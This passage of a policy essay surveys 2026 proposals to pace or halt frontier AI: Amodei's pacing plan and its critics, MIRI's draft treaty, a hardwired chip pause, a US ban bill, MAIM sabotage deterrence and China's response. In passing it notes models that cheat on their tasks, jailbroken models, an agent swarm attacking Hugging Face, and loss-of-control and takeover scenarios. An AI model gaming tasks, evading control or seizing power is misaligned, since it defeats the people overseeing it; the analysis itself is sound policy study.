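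Qian points out that American companies could widen the lead by letting AI speed up their own research, which is the process Amodei wants to restrain. She also fears that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. Amodei partly avoids this problem by asking for a waiting period now, before any new export controls have had time to work.

### Commercial interests

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first. When the September essay appeared, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic because they would require everyone else to adopt its existing testing and auditing practices.

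He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned a fifth of what the staff around them earned would eventually apply for those jobs, while evaluators on similar pay would probably depend on people with a stake in the company. He says bank supervisors can do their work because the government requires banks to accept them and can impose heavy fines.

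Amodei answers part of this criticism in the November essay, where he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and asks for a law requiring evaluators. Anthropic also gives something up by delaying pretraining. But a legal right of entry would not make evaluators independent if the company still chose them, paid them or could send them away.

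Incumbents could also gain from rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* considers this danger in the FRONTIER Act, parts of which OpenAI's lobbyists support. The bill would require only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to undergo continuing assessment by licensed outside organisations, so small laboratories would escape the heaviest duties. But very few organisations might qualify as assessors, and companies could then wait months for an appointment. The bill's sponsors anticipated this and would have the Government Accountability Office review the market for assessors every year. Representative Josh Gottheimer would have the government, rather than outside organisations, review the most advanced models.

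### Too little for safety, or too much for a close race

Zvi thinks that Amodei's measures are much too weak for the danger. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but Zvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes it can, or of how he would find out if he were wrong. A waiting period has the same weakness. It lasts 60 to 90 days whether the problem researchers find takes a week or two years to solve, and afterwards the company may proceed. Amodei can reply that his law would also require risk assessments and audits, which might reveal an unsolved problem, but that would help only if someone had the power to stop the company.

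Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the opposite complaint and agrees with Trump that whoever wins at AI wins. Amodei's rule is meant to keep China from winning, and Alberto thinks China is too far behind for pacing to endanger the Western position. But the rule protects the lead only if Americans know how large it is. If the best estimate were six months but the lead might be only three, a cautious government would keep the total delay under three months.

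Bauschard questions whether falling behind would be as dangerous as Amodei claims. He thinks Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it, because Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in frontier models would become military domination. If Bauschard is right, losing the lead for a time would not be a disaster, so the United States could slow down by more than Amodei's rule permits.

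Amodei's timetable makes the rule hard to apply. He expects his measures against China to widen the lead over three to five years, but fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months of his September essay. A slowdown soon enough to prevent this would have to rely almost entirely on the lead the United States already has.

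## The case for an international halt

Advocates of an international halt think that Amodei and the administration worry too much about who builds superintelligence first. If nobody knows how to control it, the country that builds it first is in as much danger as everyone else. The most detailed version of this argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty assumes that a superhuman AI built anywhere with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe. On that premise, a state best protects itself by halting development everywhere, including within its own borders.

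### Why a state might stop for its own sake

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies are not on course to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. An automated process sets the billions or trillions of numbers in a model, and no engineer can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. Developers still can't reliably stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or stop models from cheating on their tasks. Scher and colleagues expect harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

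These failures show that present methods are unreliable, but they do not show that extinction is likely. The authors acknowledge that experts disagree, and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38 per cent of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. A government that believed such figures would have much less reason to race while others held back, though one that put the risk at a tiny fraction of 1 per cent would probably not be persuaded.

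The authors want every country to stop because they think a partial halt would buy little time. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

They also reject waiting for clearer signs of danger, since nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, make a similar objection to Amodei's November proposals. Common Dreams reports that they think case-by-case regulation will fail because regulators can't reliably judge a model's future dangers, so companies might continue dangerous work with official approval.

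Some laboratories hope that AI will do much of the alignment research itself, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem, and that any system able to solve it may be too dangerous to trust with the work.

### The draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, would limit training, chips and research. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

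DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Under the treaty, people could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The authors set the limit low because they expect better methods to make models of any given size more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

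To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. By the proposal's calculation, such a cluster would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. An owner just below the cut-off could therefore run small experiments freely, but a banned run would be impractical.

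Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them, subject to monitoring by inspectors, cameras and power readings. Smaller clusters would be difficult to find. The authors think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their cut-off is 16, well within that last range.

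Inspectors would also follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. This concentration makes monitoring easier, but China's claim to the island complicates the diplomacy. Under the proposal, Taiwan could declare itself bound without signing, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

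The research limits are the most unusual part of the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could train it in a week. The treaty would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered computers, and on more efficient AI chips. It would still allow work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

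Under the proposal, each government would punish illegal research at home, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The proposal estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Monitoring so few people looks feasible, but a small group with a new idea and ordinary computers could escape notice, as the proposal acknowledges.

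States outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities. Abecassis describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition and compares it to earlier cases in which rivals joined forces against an urgent common threat. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large computing clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

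*AI breakout time*, a proposal written shortly before the September summit, sets the limit differently. It is modeled on the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Negotiators would choose a level of capability that nobody may reach, then restrict AI so that any country would need a known minimum time to reach it. The other countries would have that long to respond to a violation.

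### The hardwired pause

A second design would change the chips themselves. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, summarise it in a 2026 article for Mint, based on a report that they wrote with other researchers. Their "hardwired pause" works in three steps:

1. Factories stop producing chips that can train frontier models.
2. They continue to produce chips for inference, which means running a model that someone has already trained. These chips would run approved models quickly but would be impractical for training new ones.
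3. As the new chips become plentiful, owners retire the old ones, so that nobody can use them to restart the race.

One way to make an inference-only chip is to build the structure and weights of an approved model into its circuits. Such chips exist, but few customers want one that will be out of date when the next model appears. Under a pause, no new frontier models would appear, so the chips would stay useful longer.

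The professors think governments could control AI chip production because a few companies dominate it. Only the Dutch firm ASML supplies the most advanced lithography machines, and it depends on the German firm Zeiss for their mirrors. Each machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. A website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which sets out MIRI's view of the danger, also says that a few companies dominate production. On that site, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips, so the factories could keep making phone chips.

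According to the professors, anyone who wanted to train a model well beyond OpenAI's Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else. They believe a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

At the rate cited in the treaty, ten years of progress in training methods would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 59,000. A run that needs 300,000 chips today would then need about five. Progress would probably be slower under a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but controls on chips alone would not stop them from looking for better methods. The design therefore needs something like the treaty's research limits to last ten years.

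Inference-only chips also do not reduce the dangers of the models they run. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that if a dangerous system already exists, governments have to control its use, and limits on training matter less. The MIRI draft concentrates on training partly because models in August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research substantially on their own. That assumption is weaker now, if OpenAI is right about how much work its agents do. Approved models could help find methods that would undermine the pause. If their weights were built into the chip, nobody could correct a dangerous fault in a model without replacing the chip.

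### The Sanders-Casar bill and public support

In the United States, the political demand for a halt has come mainly from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar. They announced their bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra. According to Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

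*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, counts an AI as superintelligent if it can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. An AI also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. The first test is much easier to meet than the one in MIRI's treaty, which requires an AI capable of destroying humanity. A court might have to decide whether some existing models already meet the Act's first test.

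A new cabinet-level agency would write the rules that end the bill's pause on advanced development, according to MeriTalk. Violating the ban would carry a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). On the same day, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed a much milder bill, under which a federal standards institute would publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

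The bill would bind American companies whether or not China stopped. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, it would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but this would not commit any other country. Sanders compares the race to driving towards a cliff, where a driver should brake instead of easing off the accelerator. The comparison works if every country is in the same car, as MIRI believes, but the administration thinks China would continue if the United States stopped.

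The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simpler domestic halt, in which the government could require companies to use all their compute to run models for outside customers, leaving none for training. The rule would not need a definition of superintelligence. The paper proposes it only as a stopgap until better rules allow training to resume.

Campaigners often cite a late 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. The signatories chose themselves, so their number cannot show what share of the public agrees. The 2023 survey of researchers covered danger rather than policy. Neither measured support for a halt if China might continue, which is the choice a government would face. Support for a worldwide ban could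 be much larger than support for an American one.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for their treaty. They expect that will to grow if leaders come to believe in the danger, and suggest starting with declarations, secure lines of communication and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September resembles one of these steps. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* takes a similar view of how quickly political will could change, though its author is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation and more so about international restraint.

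### Military sites and states that refuse

The draft treaty has no general exemption for the armed forces. A military training run would count towards the same limits as a commercial one, which would prevent the Pentagon from getting the steady supply of better models it wants. But its authors expect military and intelligence agencies to resist inspections, so sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors. They concede that other members might see this as unfair.

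Undeclared sites are a bigger problem because the Executive Council that would govern the treaty could order an inspection of a suspected site only by consensus. The United States and China would be its first members, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Even an approved inspection would need inspectors acceptable to both countries.

Under the proposed treaty, each power would also rely on its own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. These sources might reveal a large secret data centre, but a government that suspected one and was refused an inspection would have to decide on incomplete evidence whether to abandon the treaty. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more confident that American and Chinese inspectors stationed inside the laboratories could verify a slowdown, but the inspectors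 would first need to know where all the laboratories were.

Treaty members would promise not to treat a justified attack on an illegal AI project as aggression, but a state outside the treaty would have made no such promise. The precedents in the draft include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The draft acknowledges that North Korea left the NPT and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

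The paper answers that a coalition led by Washington and Beijing could attract nearly every other country and deny chips to the rest. This is a strong reply for a nuclear-armed state that has to import its advanced chips, because members could hold it back without attacking it. The reply is weak if China or the United States refuses to join or later leaves, since China has a growing chip industry and nobody could easily force either country to give up its data centres. The paper mentions some stronger safeguards that were left out of the draft, such as switches with which each power could permanently disable the other's chips. A government that feared a surprise attack might find such a switch harder to accept than the limits themselves.

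The Berkeley professors rely more on self-interest. They argue that a state will hesitate to cheat for an immediate gain if doing so would end an agreement worth more to it in the long run. This works only if the other states can still retaliate after they discover the cheating. If a single breakout gave the cheater a decisive advantage, as Aschenbrenner fears, the other states might have no chance to punish it. So the case for the hardwired pause depends on detecting a violation during the training run.

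### What the world would give up

A halt would also delay any benefits of more capable AI. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. It cites simple growth models in which AI that can replace human labour makes the economy grow about ten times as fast. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year is about a third larger after a decade, while one that grows by 30 per cent is almost 14 times as large. If anything like this is possible, a halt of several decades would be extremely expensive, and many people would die before the medicine it delayed could help them.

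Advocates of both designs reply that people could keep using existing models. The treaty would allow research on specific applications, and the Berkeley professors suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use chips capable of training AI for declared work. While adoption remains slow, users might lose relatively little from a halt of a year or two, but they would lose more as they caught up with existing models and had no better ones to adopt.

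The forecast of very rapid growth also depends on AI that can do most human work, which is close to what advocates of a halt consider too dangerous to build. Whether the benefits justify the risk therefore depends largely on the chance of losing control. Researchers at MIRI consider delay the lesser loss because they still expect humanity to build superintelligence eventually, whereas extinction would be permanent.

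### Who would be in charge, and for how long

The treaty would give the United States and China a great deal of power. The Executive Council could amend the treaty for every member by its own consensus, and appoint and recall the head of the technical body that decides which training and research to allow. Other states could join the Council only if the existing members agreed. The American and Chinese vetoes would protect those two countries from each other, but would not protect a smaller country or a researcher whom the technical body had barred from her field.

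Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse powers to track chips and researchers, and propose to limit this through narrow mandates and transparency. They argue that the alternative is worse, because if a private company builds a superintelligence that it can control, between one and ten people might hold more power than anyone in history. That is a serious comparison for people who expect superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts that it is coming would see the treaty as creating a powerful new authority to prevent a danger that might never arise.

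The hardwired pause could concentrate economic power. If the only chips on sale ran a few approved models, the developers of those models would have no new competitors. According to the Mint article, governments would have to keep those developers from exploiting their position.

It is also unclear how a halt would end. The treaty has no expiry date, and the paper proposing it says it might have to last for decades. The paper suggests lifting the halt once alignment researchers have solved problems for years and there is a consensus that their methods would work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong protection against misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development. Researchers could hardly prove that a method works on a superintelligence without building one, so at some point the Council would have to rely on evidence from weaker systems. Either power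 could then refuse to relax the limits, perhaps because it doubted the evidence or expected the other to gain more from a restart.

A halt could also collapse before anyone had solved the problem. A leader who believed that a secret project elsewhere was close to success might see leaving the treaty and racing as the safest course. Under MIRI's draft, the world would still have many chips capable of training, so a race could resume quickly, although the Council could cap production to slow it. The hardwired pause would leave more time once owners had retired their old chips, because a state that wanted to restart would first have to manufacture new ones. In the years before the old chips were retired, the pause would have the same weakness as the treaty.

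## The case for deterring rivals by threatening their AI projects

MIRI's treaty and the hardwired pause both require rival governments to reach an agreement first. Some strategists expect rivals to restrain each other without one, because each can damage the other's AI projects. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that if a state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that a state that expected this would hold back. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which either side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

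The paper also recommends keeping advanced chips away from dangerous users and keeping the United States competitive. Countries would keep developing AI up to the point that provokes sabotage, so how much development slows depends on how much rivals will tolerate.

### Why a rival might prefer sabotage

A state that built and controlled superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals. If it lost control, it would still endanger them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that promises of peaceful use would not help, since Russia, for example, would not trust such a promise from the United States. Leaders who believe this may think it safer to attack a rival's project early than to wait.

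In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney explain how deterrence is supposed to produce restraint if the United States is ahead. China would rather risk war than be dominated, and the United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China, so the two settle for slower development. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the leader would become dominant. In April 2025, they put China only about six months behind and thought it could probably steal a leading model. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also treats the gap between the two countries as what counts, because China has little reason to attack if its AI always stays nearly as good as American AI.

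Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap of months could suddenly become enormous if one country fully automated its AI research before the other did. MAIM therefore depends on much the same forecast as Aschenbrenner's argument for keeping the lead. Aschenbrenner hoped that China would accept a deal once it had clearly lost, but Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the losing side to attack before that point.

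### From spying to physical attack

For the threat to work, each state would have to know roughly where its rival trains its best models and how much of the research there is done by AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think intelligence services need little encouragement to find out, because spying on a rival's technology is already their job.

The most clearly forbidden act is full recursive self-improvement by a large fleet of AIs, which the paper calls an "intelligence recursion." Ordinary AI assistance to human researchers would not be forbidden.

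A state that saw its rival approaching the line would start with mild measures and escalate if the rival carried on. It might first use covert operations to degrade training runs, then overt cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centres. Each step is supposed to show growing alarm and leave the rival time to stop. Under the proposal, governments would discuss these steps in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.

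Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is credible because frontier AI is easy to damage. The data centres cost billions of dollars, and they are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A company could protect itself better, but that would take time and money it would rather spend on staying ahead.

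MAIM also requires states to preserve some of this vulnerability. A country that moved its best AI project into a bunker would look as if it were preparing a bid for AI dominance, so *Superintelligence Strategy* advises governments against drastic hardening. The Pentagon would be hard to persuade, because it regards the same models as a source of military power.

MIRI's treaty also allows members to bomb an illegal project as a last resort, but it would first define what is illegal and give inspectors a chance to look. In the simplest form of MAIM, each state would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that governments would later add inspections and checks on the location of chips, and argue that the threat of sabotage could enforce an agreement. That threat could deter a breakout if the other parties noticed the violation early enough.

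### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act that triggers a response | A nuclear attack | Fully automated AI research, or another advance that a rival considers intolerable |
| Visibility of the act | Satellites and radar can detect missile launches | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is mostly hidden |
| Certainty of the response | Enough weapons would survive to retaliate | Sabotage might fail, or fear of retaliation might prevent it |
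| Ability to rebuild | Devastation would last for decades | The project might resume at another site |
| Time available | About half an hour for a missile between continents | Estimates range from days to years |

MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in when a state must act. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to respond after an attack, and it can wait because its ability to retaliate, called second-strike capability, would survive. Under MAIM, it has to act before its rival finishes. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written in early 2026, says that MAIM therefore reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes early strikes a permanent part of the system.

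Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of pre-emption and say they used the nuclear parallel mainly to explain it. They want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can build something more stable. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but China, unlike Iran, could answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

They also say that MAIM does not require the victim to know who sabotaged it, because the risk of sabotage deters either way. That is true of the general risk, but early sabotage works poorly as a warning if the victim doesn't know who was behind it. A company whose training run failed for no clear reason might blame its own engineers and start again.

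### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published the first prominent critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, as a commentary for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a successful project is worth 100 to a state and costs 10 to attempt, and that sabotage would stop it four times out of five. The attempt is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 on average, and giving up is worth 0, so the state would still try. The threat deters only if sabotage works more than nine times in ten, or if the attack harms the state beyond stopping the project. The saboteur could do more harm with a larger attack, but that would also increase the danger of war.

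Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would help even against a state that raced regardless. That state would have to spend resources on protecting its project, which would slow its research. If rivals reserved their worst threats for the most dangerous methods, it might choose safer ones. And if it ignored every warning, the others would know its intentions. These benefits would make the race slower and better understood, but would not stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe a state would race at all costs against such a response, but this is a prediction, since leaders have never faced the choice.

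### Unclear lines and early strikes

Wildeford and Delaney call the lack of a clear threshold a "salami slicing problem", because a laboratory can automate its research a little at a time and no single step looks worth a war. Governments also regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous, and the threat would not be believable until that changed.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a vague threshold can still deter. No rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja expect regular talks to make the thresholds clearer over time. The comparison is imperfect because a company that automates another tenth of its research may not know it has alarmed anyone, whereas attackers who shut down a power grid know they have attacked.

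Another difficulty is that a rival might not have time to respond. David Abecassis warns in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. They suggest that states agree on an earlier line if the shorter estimate proves right, but enforcing it would require knowing even more about what laboratories are doing.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. A government that cannot see how far its rival has come may strike too late or over a false alarm. According to the RAND commentary, the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". It also notes that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike. This gives the trailing state a reason to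 attack early and the leading state a reason to hurry and conceal its progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja say the problem these critics describe comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist with or without MAIM. They think agreed warnings and greater openness would make a panicked attack less likely. That is a fair answer if MAIM includes inspections. Without them, openness is risky, because the information that would reassure a rival would also help it choose a target.

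### Dispersed computing and copied models

The threat also depends on whether a rival's AI sites can be attacked effectively. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind the much smaller number of large centres where companies do frontier work. Damaging one of those might interrupt a project, but an interruption is useful only if it lasts. Wildeford and Delaney note that a company could rebuild or move the work, and that developers are learning to train models across scattered sites. A company that had stored copies of the model's weights elsewhere would not have to start again.

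Stealing a rival's model weights could also make sabotage unnecessary. A comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that such theft is itself a kind of MAIM attack, because it narrows the gap between rivals without destroying anything. This would ease the fear of domination but increase the danger of losing control of the AI, since two states would then have the model.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles. Yet Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. He also wants both powers to formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and he calls for better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, likewise favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout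 Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) and do not propose restricting the pace of AI.

Whether hardening data centres calms or provokes a rival depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so that no country ever has a single moment to seize control. In that case, a well-defended data centre threatens no one. But if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that automated research could quickly produce an overwhelming advantage, the same defences would remove the rival's last means of preventing that advantage, and the rival might attack before the defences were finished.

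### Escalation between nuclear powers

Wildeford and Delaney think the threat's biggest weakness is the danger of escalation. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which suggested that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who took that seriously might prefer to live with American dominance. The United States could also try to defeat MAIM by promising massive retaliation, hardening its projects and keeping their progress secret. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreements on red lines and escalation.

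Hendrycks and Khoja consider sabotage a form of self-defence because they see the bid for total dominance as the real aggression. Even if they are right, the country under attack would be unlikely to agree. The sabotage might also come at a bad time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. During such a crisis, a cyberattack on an American data centre could look like the start of an invasion.

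### What 2026 has changed

Full recursive self-improvement, the act MAIM is meant to deter, is closer than it was when *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. OpenAI's claims about its agents and the warning from Britain's AI Security Institute both suggest this, but a rival could not learn from either how close any laboratory is. Amodei's proposed law would forbid such self-improvement. If Congress passed the law and China could check that American companies obeyed, China would have less reason to attack them.

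Stronger cyber capabilities make sabotage easier, at least until defenders catch up. They also create the danger of an attack that nobody ordered, which MAIM is badly suited to handle. If the swarm that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing could have taken the attack for the first step in an American escalation. Washington might be able to use the new incident channel to explain what had happened, but Beijing would have to believe the explanation.

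Military writers increasingly discuss data centres as targets. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect the largest campuses to become high-value strategic targets. According to the OECD's machine-written summary, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), the think tank CNAS went further in September and suggested military strikes on Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching artificial general intelligence first. As the summary describes it, that proposal would protect an American lead, whereas MAIM is supposed to restrain the United States as well.

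No government appears to have adopted MAIM as its doctrine. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, has urged policymakers to implement the strategy. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the people who proposed MAIM, predicted that it would become the default as countries recognized the danger. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, and Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He was writing before the July attack, but that same month *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still treated a framework for deterring attacks on American AI assets as work to be done.

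Either government may have secret plans to sabotage the other's laboratories. Such plans could stop a project, but they could deter the other government only if it knew about them.

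## How China and other governments see a slowdown

China's leaders say AI must stay under human control and have agreed to discuss its risks with the United States. But Beijing rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September 2026, mainly because his plan would also keep advanced chips out of China. Most other governments have no leading laboratory to slow down, though several control machines, sites or markets that an international limit would depend on.

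### Why Beijing called the proposal a Cold War tactic

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's essay on 14 September, two days after it appeared. He said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). That weekend, a top Chinese security official had accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hold back innovation elsewhere.

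Global Times made the case at greater length in an editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily, so its editorials usually fit the party line but are not formal policy. 14ymedio's *China acusa a EE UU de librar una "guerra fría"* reports that the editorial objected to Amodei's proposals on chip sales, distillation and the security of model weights. The newspaper claimed that Amodei wants to strangle Chinese development first and negotiate a slowdown only once the gap has widened. It called this a hidden agenda, although Amodei argues openly for a wider lead.

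A country that is behind might object even to a limit that binds both sides equally. Suppose China is eight months behind and both countries then work at half speed. Chinese laboratories would need 16 months instead of eight to reach today's American level, so the American lead in months would double. Chip controls that slowed China further would lengthen it more. A fixed ceiling on capability would have the opposite effect, because the Americans would have to stop at the ceiling while China caught up. By this reasoning, China should prefer a ceiling and the United States a speed limit, though this is not a stated Chinese position.

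The editorial also claimed that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI, as NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports. This is plausible if China is shut out of safety knowledge, since a laboratory that can't learn from others' accidents may repeat them. The argument is weaker against chip controls, because they also limit how capable a Chinese model can become.

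The dispute over distillation had begun months earlier. In April Guo called American accusations about the intellectual property of AI laboratories "utterly groundless" and demanded an end to "technological coercion", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. Beijing replied that the practice is common in the industry and that Washington was applying a double standard. In this second reply, Beijing disputed whether distillation is wrong more than whether it happens.

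Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Chinese officials were also suspicious of the alarm about AI, but they thought it would benefit the United States.

Chinese scholars and companies do more than repeat the government's position. The Fudan analysis of Anthropic's plans discusses a pause that laboratories in several countries would join and verify. *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, by another Fudan scholar (Jang, 2026), uses the company's dispute with the Pentagon to discuss how governments should manage military AI. Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek attacked Anthropic far more harshly than any ministry did.

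### What China wants from AI

Xi often presents AI as a source of growth. Opening the APEC meeting in Shenzhen on 18 November, he called for closer cooperation on AI and for turning innovation into economic momentum, according to AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These targets depend more on cheap, widely available models than on having the best one, so a slowdown at the frontier would do them little harm at first. Chip controls could do more harm, because running existing models for hundreds of millions of people also takes many chips.

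China also wants its AI industry to sell abroad. Its models are often cheaper to use than American ones, and Xi promotes the country as a pioneer of open-source AI. Many Chinese developers publish their model weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models. An agreement that banned publishing the weights of advanced models would take away this advantage, even if it let both countries train at the same speed.

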